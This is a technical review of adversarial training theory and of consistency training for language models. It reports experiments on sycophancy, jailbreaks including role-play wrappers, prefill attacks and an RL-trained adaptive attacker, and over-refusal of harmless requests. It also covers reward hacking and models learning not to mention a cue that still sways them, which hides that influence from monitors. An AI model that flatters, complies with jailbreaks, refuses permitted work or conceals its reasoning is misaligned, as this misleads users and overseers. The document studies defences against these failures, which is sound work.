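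It has been proved that no convex margin loss is calibrated for this problem. Calibration fails at inputs where the two labels are nearly equally likely. When η = ½, a score of α has expected loss ½φ(α) + ½φ(−α), which by convexity is at least φ(0). A score of zero is therefore always a minimiser of the expected loss. But an attacker can push a score of zero into either class, so the prediction is wrong under attack whichever label occurs. A prediction whose score is further than ε from zero is wrong only half the time.

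When both labels are equally likely, a calibrated loss must give scores near zero a higher expected loss than scores far from zero. The sigmoid loss 1/(1 + exp(α)) does not, because φ(α) + φ(−α) is always 1. Shifting it to the right makes it calibrated. With a shift of 1, the expected loss is 0.73 at a score of zero and 0.55 at a score of 3, and it approaches 0.5 for very large scores. The ramp loss, which falls in a straight line from 1 to 0 and is flat on both sides, also becomes calibrated with a suitable shift.

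Their experiments on MNIST partly support the theory. They trained linear classifiers to tell the digit 0 from each of the other digits, with ε = 0.1. Against 1, robust error was 3.4% with the shifted ramp loss, 8.7% with the hinge and 32.1% with the logistic loss. But the hinge, which is not calibrated, matched the ramp against 5, at 23.3% each, and did marginally better against 6.

#### Why calibration was not enough

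The 2020 paper also stated that calibration implies consistency. Awasthi, Frank and colleagues (2021) disproved this in *Calibration and Consistency of Adversarial Surrogate Losses*. They showed that, for the same linear classifiers, no continuous margin loss, calibrated or not, is consistent without assumptions about the data.

One of their experiments illustrates the failure. Inputs lie evenly on a circle of radius 1, and an attacker can move each by up to ε, about 0.71. All inputs in the two right-hand quadrants are labelled +1, and all those in the lower left quadrant are labelled −1. In the upper left quadrant, a quarter of the labels are +1 and the rest −1. At this ε, a linear classifier can be robustly correct only on inputs within 45° of its weight vector or of the opposite direction.

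The best direction for the vector is 45°. It then covers the whole of the upper right and lower left quadrants, where the labels are reliable, and has a robust error of 50%. Minimising the hinge loss instead gives a direction of about 8°, so the opposite arc includes 37° of the upper left quadrant, where a quarter of the labels disagree, and robust error rises to 52.6%. The ramp, sigmoid and logistic losses lead to nearly the same direction as the hinge loss, although the ramp and sigmoid losses are calibrated.

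Bao and colleagues responded with a corrigendum in which they rewrote the whole paper. They withdrew the claim about consistency and corrected their definition of calibration. Their main calibration results still held, with small changes.

Meunier and colleagues found another source of confusion in earlier papers, which had counted a score of zero as wrong for both labels. This convention makes a convex loss fail even without an attacker when all the inputs are identical and a fair coin decides the label. A score of zero then minimises the hinge loss but counts as wrong every time, while any other score is wrong half the time. Counting zero as +1 removes this artefact, but the negative result still holds. Meunier and colleagues proved that no convex margin loss is adversarially calibrated, so none is consistent, even if the classifier can be any function.

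### A counterexample with coin-flip labels

The failure for unrestricted classifiers can be worked out by hand. Suppose the inputs are spread evenly over an interval of width ε and a fair coin decides each label. An attacker who can move an input by ε can move it anywhere in the interval. No classifier can have an error below ½ on these labels, and a constant classifier has error ½ even under attack, because its prediction never changes.

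For n = 1, 2, …, the classifier f_n gives a score of −1/n to the left of the centre and 1/n everywhere else. The attacker can move any input to the half where the score has the wrong sign for its label, so every f_n has a robust error of 1.

The hinge loss gives no sign of this. For each input, the worst-case value of y·f_n(x′) is −1/n, so the loss is 1 + 1/n. No classifier can have an average below 1, because even without an attacker the expected hinge loss on a fair coin is at least 1. So the sequence approaches the optimum:

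| Classifier | Adversarial hinge loss | Robust error |
|---|---|---|
| f₁ | 2 | 100% |
| f₁₀ | 1.1 | 100% |
| f₁₀₀ | 1.01 | 100% |
| f₁₀₀₀ | 1.001 | 100% |
| Constant score of 1 | 1 | 50% |

This example is a version of one in *The Adversarial Consistency of Surrogate Risks for Binary Classification* (Frank and Niles-Weed, 2023), which was adapted from Meunier and colleagues. Frank and Niles-Weed's example uses a ball of inputs in any number of dimensions, an attacker who can move an input to any point in the ball, and a score that is positive at a single point.

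BETA training does not avoid the problem. With two classes, cross-entropy and the hinge loss both fall as the margin rises, so the perturbation that gives the worst margin also gives the highest loss. The margin attack is then the same as the ordinary attack, and the defender faces the same sequence. Separating the two objectives does not solve the defender's problem, which occurs even with two classes, because it only corrects a mistake that the attacker can make when there are at least three.

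### Which losses are consistent

Frank and Niles-Weed found the exact condition, for continuous losses that never rise with the score and tend to zero. Such a loss is adversarially consistent if and only if

the lowest value of ½φ(α) + ½φ(−α) over all α is less than φ(0)

In other words, some score far from zero must be strictly cheaper than zero when the label is a coin flip.

| Loss | φ(0) | Lowest expected loss on a fair coin | Consistent? |
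|---|---|---|---|
| Hinge | 1 | 1 | No |
| Logistic, base 2 | 1 | 1 | No |
| Sigmoid | 0.5 | 0.5 | No |
| Sigmoid, shifted by 1 | 0.73 | 0.5 | Yes |
| ρ-margin | 1 | 0.5 | Yes |

The ρ-margin loss equals 1 for negative scores, falls linearly to 0 at a score of ρ, and stays at 0 for higher scores. On the coin-flip data, its worst-case value is 1 for every f_n but averages 0.5 for a constant score of ρ, so the sequence stays far from the optimum. The general proof is similar in that, when the condition holds, the best score for any η is at least some fixed distance from zero, and a sequence that approaches the optimum cannot have scores that shrink towards zero around the inputs that matter.

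Consistency alone gives no rate, so a loss could be very close to its minimum while the error is still far from its minimum. For the ρ-margin loss, Frank and Niles-Weed also proved that the excess robust error is at most proportional to the excess loss. *Fundamental Novel Consistency Theory* (2025), whose loss outperformed TRADES in the comparisons described earlier, uses quantitative guarantees of this kind.

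These losses are harder to train with. The ρ-margin loss is flat wherever the prediction is wrong, so a misclassified image has no gradient, the same defect that rules out the 0-1 loss. The shifted sigmoid has a gradient everywhere, but at a score of −5 with a shift of 1 its slope is only about 0.002. The theorems describe what happens if training reaches the optimum, and convex losses became standard because they make the optimum easier to reach.

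### Adding a matching term to the counterexample

These theorems cover only losses that compare a score with a label. ALP and TRADES add a distance between two outputs to a classification loss, so the theorems do not settle whether either method is consistent. But if the coin-flip sequence f_n brings a method's total loss to its minimum, that method cannot be consistent.

A squared distance does not help. The scores of f_n differ by at most 2/n, so the largest squared distance is 4/n². With a pairing weight of 6, this adds 0.24 to the adversarial hinge loss at n = 10 and 0.0024 at n = 100. The matching term shrinks faster than the excess hinge loss, so the total still tends to 1, the minimum, even though an attacker can change the prediction on every input.

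The matching term in the TRADES theorem instead applies φ to the product f(x)·f(x′)/λ. With the hinge loss, its worst-case value for f_n is 1 + 1/(λn²). The clean hinge loss of f_n averages exactly 1, so the total tends to 2. A constant score of 1 also has a clean loss of 1, but its matching term is zero when λ is at most 1, so its total is 1, half the limit for f_n. When λ is greater than 1, the constant's total is 2 − 1/λ, so the gap narrows as λ grows but never closes.

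For this distribution and λ ≤ 1, minimising the product-form loss also minimises the error. The clean loss is at least 1, so if the total loss of a sequence of classifiers tends to 1, the matching term must tend to zero. That term is never less than the share of inputs on which an attacker can change the prediction, so this share also tends to zero, leaving only the unavoidable error of ½.

The same calculation gives different results for the cross-entropy in the published TRADES algorithm and the KL divergence in most code. For f₁₀ the two predictions are about (0.525, 0.475) and (0.475, 0.525). The KL divergence between them is 0.005 in natural logarithms, and it shrinks at the same rate as the squared distance. The cross-entropy stays at about 1 bit because both predictions are nearly ties. The table gives each total in the limit, with a pairing weight of 6 for the distances and λ = 1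 for the product form. The two TRADES rows at the bottom use base-2 logarithms.

| Total loss | Limit for f_n | Best constant score | Rules out f_n? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial hinge | 1 | 1 | No |
| Adversarial hinge + squared distance | 1 | 1 | No |
| Clean hinge + product form | 2 | 1 | Yes |
| Clean cross-entropy + KL divergence | 1 | 1 | No |
| Clean cross-entropy + cross-entropy between predictions | 7 | about 3.7 | Yes |

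The cross-entropy version rules out the sequence only if the pairing weight is above 1. At a weight of 1, moving a constant score away from zero lowers the matching term by making the predictions more certain, but raises the clean loss by slightly more. The constant score with the lowest total loss is therefore zero, at 2 bits, and the total loss of f_n tends to the same value.

A loss can rule out one bad sequence and still be inconsistent. In the earlier example with alternating classes, the classifier with twice the robust error had the lower total loss under the product form with λ = 4.

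### How much depends on the data

The coin-flip data are an extreme case, since the labels carry no information and the attacker can move any input anywhere. Consistency requires a loss to work on every distribution, so a loss that fails on this one is inconsistent, but it may still work on the data people care about.

An adversarial Bayes classifier is a classifier with the lowest possible robust error, and a distribution may have several. *Adversarial Consistency and the Uniqueness of the Adversarial Bayes Classifier* (Frank, 2024) shows that if the inputs have a probability density, a convex loss that satisfies the basic conditions above is consistent for a distribution exactly when the distribution's adversarial Bayes classifier is unique, under a particular sense of uniqueness.

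Uniqueness here ignores differences that don't affect the error. A classifier can be described by the region where it predicts +1. Two best classifiers count as the same if every region that contains their overlap and stays within their union is also a best classifier. On the coin-flip data, "always +1" and "always −1" are both best, but the classifier that splits the interval at its centre lies between them and has a robust error of 100%. The best classifier is therefore not unique, so minimising the convex loss need not minimise the robust error.

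Frank gives two examples with Gaussian classes on a line. If the classes have the same spread but different means, the best classifier is unique only when ε is less than half the distance between the means. With means of 0 and 2, a convex loss works for any ε below 1. When ε is 1 or more, the attacker can shift each class by 1 towards the other so that they coincide, which recreates the coin flip. If the classes have the same mean but different spreads, the best classifier is unique for every ε, so a convex loss can work even when the classes overlap heavily.

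Convex losses can also be calibrated under other assumptions about the data. Bao and colleagues show that, for linear models, the hinge loss is calibrated if |2η − 1| is always above some positive constant, which keeps the label probabilities away from 50%. For the logistic loss, that constant must exceed tanh(ε/2). With ε = 0.1, this means that one label must have a probability of more than about 52.5% at every input.

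The most favourable case is data on which some classifier has zero robust error, for example because the two classes are more than 2ε apart. Meunier and colleagues proved that in this case every margin loss that is calibrated in the ordinary sense, including the hinge and logistic losses, is adversarially consistent, assuming the classifier can be any function.

Minimising a surrogate loss may not minimise a linear classifier's robust error, even when the data are perfectly separable. Awasthi and colleagues placed two classes on vertical line segments 0.218 apart and set ε to 0.1, so a vertical boundary classifies every input correctly under attack. Minimising the hinge loss gave a robust error of 7.0%, the logistic loss 7.6% and an ordinary ramp loss 7.8%. These losses keep falling as scores increase, so minimising them tilts the boundary to raise the scores of points far along the segments,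 which exposes others near the middle. Minimising a ρ-margin loss gave no robust error when ρ was chosen so that the vertical boundary already brought the loss to zero.

It is hard to tell which of these cases applies to photographs. Frank's method for checking uniqueness works only in one dimension, and a CIFAR-10 image has 3,072. She leaves the general case open. Bartoldson and colleagues found that perturbations at the usual ε made some CIFAR-10 images look like a different class to people, so the classes may not be fully separated at that ε.

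## Matching outputs on clean and adversarial prompts in language models

Language models also respond well to some inputs and badly to slightly altered copies. A model that answers a factual question correctly may change its answer when the user suggests a wrong one, which researchers call sycophancy. Jailbreaks disguise a harmful request, for example as role-play, and may get a model to comply when it would refuse the plain request. Consistency training applies output matching to these cases by training a model to respond to the altered prompt as it does to the plain one.

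In *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks*, Irpan, Turner and colleagues (2025) tested two versions of the idea on Google's Gemma and Gemini models. Several groups followed in 2026, and their results partly conflict.

### From images to prompts

| | Image classifier | Language model |
|---|---|---|
| Clean input | Unaltered image | Plain question or request |
| Adversarial input | Image changed by at most ε | The same prompt with a misleading cue or a jailbreak wrapper |
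| What the loss compares | Logits or class probabilities | Probabilities of response tokens, or internal states |
| What counts as an error | A wrong class | A verdict that the model complied or was sycophantic |

Pres, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, score a pair of responses 0 if they are consistent and −1 if they are not, which is the negative of the disagreement indicator. They add a loss on individual responses to prevent trivial solutions, as ALP and TRADES do with a classification loss.

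With multiple-choice questions, a program can check whether the model chose the suggested answer. For jailbreaks, a second language model usually judges the response, and it makes mistakes. Irpan and colleagues checked their judge by hand on responses likely to be borderline. They agreed with 91% of its verdicts on whether a response was unsafe, but only 79% of its verdicts on whether the model had refused a harmless request.

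A small matching loss guarantees less for prompts than for images. For images, ε defines which changes count, so robust error is exactly defined. Prompts have no such limit, so a measured success rate applies only to the cues and wrappers that somebody wrote. Training also often lacks an inner maximisation. Irpan and colleagues, for example, prepare their wrapped prompts in advance, so the loss may be low while some other wrapper still works.

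A language model also has many acceptable outputs, so two refusals in different words can have a large matching loss even though they get the same verdict. A single token (a word or part of one) can reverse the verdict and barely affect the loss. Suppose a response has 200 tokens, of which 199 are explanation with a cross-entropy of 0.5 each and one is the answer letter. If the cross-entropy of the correct letter rises from 0.05 to 3, its probability falls from 95% to 5%, but the average loss rises by only 3%.

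### Matching the response

Bias-augmented consistency training (BCT), which Chua and colleagues introduced in 2024, works on the text of the response:

1. Give the plain prompt x to the starting model and save its response y.
2. Pair y with the wrapped prompt x′.
3. Fine-tune the model to lower −ln P_θ(y | x′), the cross-entropy of the saved response.

Let p be the starting model's distribution over whole responses to the clean prompt, and let q be the distribution over whole responses to the wrapped prompt under the model being trained. The starting model stays frozen, so the average gradient of BCT is that of KL(p ‖ q) with a stop-gradient on p.

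Freezing the target can still leave a trivial solution. For their jailbreak training, Irpan and colleagues keep only requests that the starting model refuses when asked plainly but answers when wrapped in a jailbreak prompt. Every target is therefore a refusal, so a model that refuses everything, like a classifier that ignores its input, could have a very low loss.

### Matching internal states

Activation consistency training (ACT), which Irpan and colleagues introduced, acts on the model's internal state before it starts to respond. A transformer, the usual kind of language model, keeps a vector of numbers for each token, called the residual stream, and each layer reads it and adds to it. ACT minimises

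average over layers l and positions t of ‖h_(l,t)(x′; θ) − h_(l,t)(x; θ₀)‖²

where h is the residual stream, θ the current weights and θ₀ the frozen starting weights. The average covers only the tokens at the end that both prompts share, because matching every position made training unstable. This restriction weakens ACT against jailbreaks that add text at the end.

Irpan and colleagues first tested whether matching internal states could work by copying the plain prompt's states into Gemma 2 2B while it processed the wrapped prompt. This simulates an ACT loss of zero over the prompt. The model avoided the suggested wrong answer 86% of the time, compared with 49% without copying. Copying the states at a single layer gave 65%. They attribute the remaining 14% of cases to ordinary factual errors and to the model attending to the cue while generating its response.

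### The 2025 results

For sycophancy, Irpan and colleagues trained on multiple-choice questions in which the user prefers a wrong answer, then tested on MMLU, a broad exam-style benchmark. They compared BCT and ACT with direct preference optimisation (DPO), which makes the response to the plain prompt more likely relative to the response to the wrapped prompt. The table gives the share of questions on which the model avoided the suggested answer.

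| Model | Before training | BCT | ACT | DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 48.9% | 61.7% | 64.0% | 72.0% |
| Gemma 2 27B | 70.4% | 80.0% | 82.4% | 71.9% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 62.1% | 74.0% | 73.3% | 66.1% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 67.8% | 79.5% | 80.1% | 72.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 86.0% | 89.2% | 86.7% | 73.0% |

BCT and ACT did about equally well, and accuracy on questions without a cue changed by at most 2.5 points. Training on the model's own responses helped preserve this accuracy, which fell from 90.3% to 66.4% when Irpan and colleagues trained Gemini on old responses from GPT-3.5 Turbo instead.

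For jailbreaks, they built 830 to 1,330 training pairs per model and measured two errors: complying with harmful requests and refusing harmless ones. These are the results for Gemini 2.5 Flash. ClearHarm and WildguardTest contain harmful requests, and the other two sets contain harmless ones.

| Training | ClearHarm, attacks that succeed | WildguardTest, attacks that succeed | WildJailbreak, requests answered | XSTest, requests answered |
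|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 67.8% | 47.2% | 98.1% | 89.5% |
| BCT | 2.9% | 8.4% | 73.1% | 77.9% |
| ACT | 52.2% | 24.0% | 95.2% | 81.4% |
| DPO | 3.5% | 8.1% | 63.8% | 83.7% |
| Responses from Gemini 2.0 Flash | 11.2% | 13.9% | 87.5% | 82.6% |

BCT stopped nearly all the ClearHarm attacks, but the share of harmless WildJailbreak requests that the model refused rose from 2% to 27%. Part of the drop in successful attacks may therefore come from a general tendency to refuse. The harmless requests deliberately resemble harmful ones, so the model would refuse less often in ordinary use, and the sample is small (105 requests). Irpan and colleagues expect that adding examples of harmless requests with helpful answers would reduce the problem, but they did not test this. The side effect was smaller on Gemma 3 27B, where BCT cut the success rate of ClearHarm attacks from 76.4% to 11.0% and the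 share of harmless WildJailbreak requests answered fell from 97.1% to 89.4%.

Lowering one of the two losses does not necessarily lower the other. When Irpan and colleagues tracked both on Gemma 3 4B, BCT increased the distance between internal states, and ACT barely lowered the cross-entropy of the saved responses. Both methods still reduced sycophancy, so neither loss has to be small for the error rate to fall.

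### On-policy matching and adaptive attacks

BCT trains on responses that the starting model wrote to plain prompts, so the model gets no feedback on what it would write after a wrapped one. Han, Fujimoto and colleagues (2026), in *On-Policy Consistency Training Improves LLM Safety with Minimal Capability Degradation*, reverse this. At each step, the current model writes a response to the wrapped prompt, and a frozen copy that has only the plain prompt scores it. The loss for each token is

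ln P_θ(y_t | x′, earlier tokens) − ln P_θ₀(y_t | x, earlier tokens)

Its average estimates KL(q ‖ p), the opposite direction from BCT. This direction suits a task with many acceptable answers. Suppose the frozen copy refuses in ten equally likely wordings and the trained model always uses one of them. KL(q ‖ p) is then ln 10, or about 2.3, for the whole response, but KL(p ‖ q) is infinite because the trained model never uses the other nine.

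The drawback is that KL(q ‖ p) saturates, so its gradient is weak when the model nearly always complies with a wrapped request and the frozen copy nearly always refuses the plain one.

Three open models gave the suggested wrong answer on an average of 15.4% of questions before training, 11.2% after BCT and 8.1% after on-policy training. Models sometimes pick that answer even without the cue. Subtracting the rate at which they do so leaves a cue effect of 9.7 percentage points before training, 5.5 after BCT and 2.4 after on-policy training.

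For jailbreaks, Han and colleagues trained on 100 harmful requests and tested on others. They tested first with a fixed set of attacks, then with an adaptive attacker. The adaptive attacker was a language model that they trained by reinforcement learning against each defended model separately, and it had up to 40 attempts at each request. The table gives the success rate of the fixed attacks, then of the adaptive ones.

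| Model | No defence | BCT | On-policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 31.6% → 95% | 0.0% → 16.9% | 0.0% → 0.0% |
| Qwen3-8B | 37.8% → 100% | 4.1% → 12.0% | 0.0% → 1.2% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 36.2% → 94% | 0.0% → 0.0% | 1.1% → 0.0% |

(These come from the detailed results. The abstract and main text give different averages for BCT.)

On Qwen3-4B, BCT blocked every fixed attack, but the adaptive attacker succeeded on one request in six, much as longer PGD runs showed that ALP was less robust than it had seemed. The on-policy figures are also upper bounds on robustness, because the adaptive attacker started from examples of the same role-play style that the defences had trained on, and Han and colleagues did not test other styles. With 83 test requests, zero successful attacks is compatible with a true attack success rate of about 4%.

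BCT's perfect score on gpt-oss-20b is misleading because training severely damaged the model's abilities. Its accuracy on MATH-500, a set of mathematics problems, fell from 90.6% to 6.8%, and a model that can hardly answer anything is unlikely to give useful help with a harmful request. After on-policy training, its accuracy was still 88.4%. However, on-policy training did not always preserve ability as well as the paper's title suggests. On Qwen3-8B, it lowered accuracy from 80.8% to 59.2%, close to the 57.4% after BCT.

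The comparison may also be unfair to BCT. Han and colleagues trained it for five to nine passes over the jailbreak data at ten times the learning rate of on-policy training, whereas Irpan and colleagues used a single pass. The damage to gpt-oss-20b could come from the number of passes and the learning rate as much as from the loss.

### Matching at different layers

Gautam, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Consistency Training Along the Transformer Stack*, compared BCT and ACT with two new methods that match quantities inside the model. One uses cosine distance to match the activations of the MLP, the part of each layer that processes every token separately. The other uses the Jensen–Shannon divergence, a symmetric measure based on KL divergence, to match the attention weights, which determine how much each token draws on the tokens before it.

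The table shows averages over five open models. The middle column shows how much of a cue's original effect on the answer remained after training, measured on kinds of cue not used in training.

| What training matches | Effect of the cue that remained | ClearHarm attacks that succeed |
|---|---|---|
| No training | 100% | 35% |
| Response (BCT) | 78% | 36% |
| Residual stream (ACT) | 4% | – |
| MLP activations | 19% | 37% |
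| Attention | 2% | 27% |

(The paper gives ACT figures for jailbreaks in one place and states in another that it did not run that test, so the table omits them.)

These results contradict those of Irpan and colleagues, who found in 2025 that BCT worked as well as ACT against sycophancy and far better against jailbreaks. In the later study, BCT removed about a fifth of the cue's effect and did not reduce jailbreaks. Both studies tested Gemma 3 27B, where the success rate of ClearHarm attacks fell from 76.4% to 11.0% after BCT in the earlier study but went from 49% to 51% in the later one.

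The studies used different training data, attacks and settings, and neither isolates the cause. Gautam and colleagues had only 164 suitable requests for that model, but a shortage of data probably isn't the whole explanation, since BCT worked against the fixed attacks of Han and colleagues after training on 100 requests. Irpan and colleagues searched over learning rates for each method, which may have mattered more than the amount of data.

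Attention matching lowered the success rate on four models but raised it from 6% to 27% on Qwen3-4B, an increase that the average doesn't show. The gains on sycophancy were also limited. On a separate benchmark where 50% means no sycophancy, the untrained models averaged 90%, and all four methods left them between 78% and 84%.

Internal matching also fails when the attack is not in the prompt. In a prefill attack, the attacker supplies the opening words of the model's response. The prompt is unchanged, so matching states over it provides almost no training signal. BCT compares responses, and it reduced the extra compliance from these attacks from 44 percentage points to zero.

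Training against one failure can make another worse. Gautam and colleagues used BCT to keep Gemma 3 27B calm when a user repeatedly rejected its answers. It worked, but the jailbreak success rate rose from 49% to 87%. They suggest the model learned to keep engaging under pressure, which is the wrong response to a harmful request.

### Matching only the verdict

BCT trains the model to match the whole saved response, not just its final answer. That response came from a prompt without the cue, so it never mentions the cue, and training penalises the model for mentioning it. Imran, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Consistency Training while Mitigating Obfuscation via Rate Matching*, found that models can learn not to mention a cue that still influences them. On questions where adding the cue had switched the answer to the suggested one, the models' reasoning mentioned the cue much less often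 after BCT, which would make its influence harder for a human monitor to notice.

Their alternative matches only how often the model follows the cue. It samples 128 responses to each version of a question and rewards each response to the version with the cue by

−(r′ − r)(T − r′)

where r and r′ are the rates of giving the suggested answer without and with the cue, and T is 1 if this response gave it and 0 if not. If the rates are 5% and 40%, a response that follows the cue gets −0.21 and one that does not gets +0.14.

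Reinforcement learning can train a language model directly on the 0-1 loss, which records whether a response is bad, without measuring a distance between outputs. A small change to a classifier's weights usually leaves its predicted class the same, so the 0-1 loss gives no useful gradient. A language model samples its responses, so the probability of a bad one changes smoothly with the weights, and reinforcement learning can estimate the gradient of that probability from the samples.

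Imran and colleagues trained on one type of cue and tested on five others. On Llama 3.1 8B, rate matching and BCT reduced cue-following equally. On gpt-oss-20b, rate matching reduced it, but BCT had no significant effect on average. Rate matching mostly preserved mentions of the cue, except on gpt-oss-20b with the type of cue used in training. It needed 64 questions, compared with at least 2,000 for BCT, but required sampling more than 16,000 responses to those questions.

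### When the plain response is wrong

All these methods assume the model behaves well on the plain prompt. If it does not, matching copies the error, as when a classifier gives the same wrong class to both images. Africa and Mani (2026), in *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment*, tested this by first fine-tuning open models to have a particular fault. In models that were already sycophantic, ACT raised the rate of sycophancy by 18.8 points and BCT by 10.0. ACT lowered it in only two of 20 runs and BCT in seven, so the evidence against BCT is weaker.

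Africa and Mani attribute the difference from the 2025 results to the starting models. The models Irpan and colleagues started with usually answered plain questions without sycophancy, so their saved responses were good targets. In a related comparison across Llama models, consistency training raised sycophancy by 19.8 points in base models but had almost no effect on versions already tuned to follow instructions.

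Copying cannot explain all the results, because the same training reduced other faults. Reward hacking, in which a model exploits flaws in how a task is scored, fell by 55.2 points with ACT and 48.5 with BCT. Africa and Mani suggest that consistency training removes faults that vary from one prompt to the next and strengthens those that stay the same. As evidence, they found that a small and a large model's responses to the same prompts differed about ten times as much for reward hacking as for sycophancy. This evidence is indirect because it compares two models rather than one model's responses to related prompts.

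A model trained on good targets can still learn too broad a rule. An image perturbation contains no useful information for the classifier, but a user's suggestion may be right. In the sycophancy data used by Irpan and colleagues and by Han and colleagues, the suggested answer was always wrong, so a model could do well by ignoring every suggestion. *Consistency Training Suppresses Cue Following Without Teaching Cue Selectivity* (2026) reports that this kind of training makes models follow cues less without teaching them which cues are worth following.
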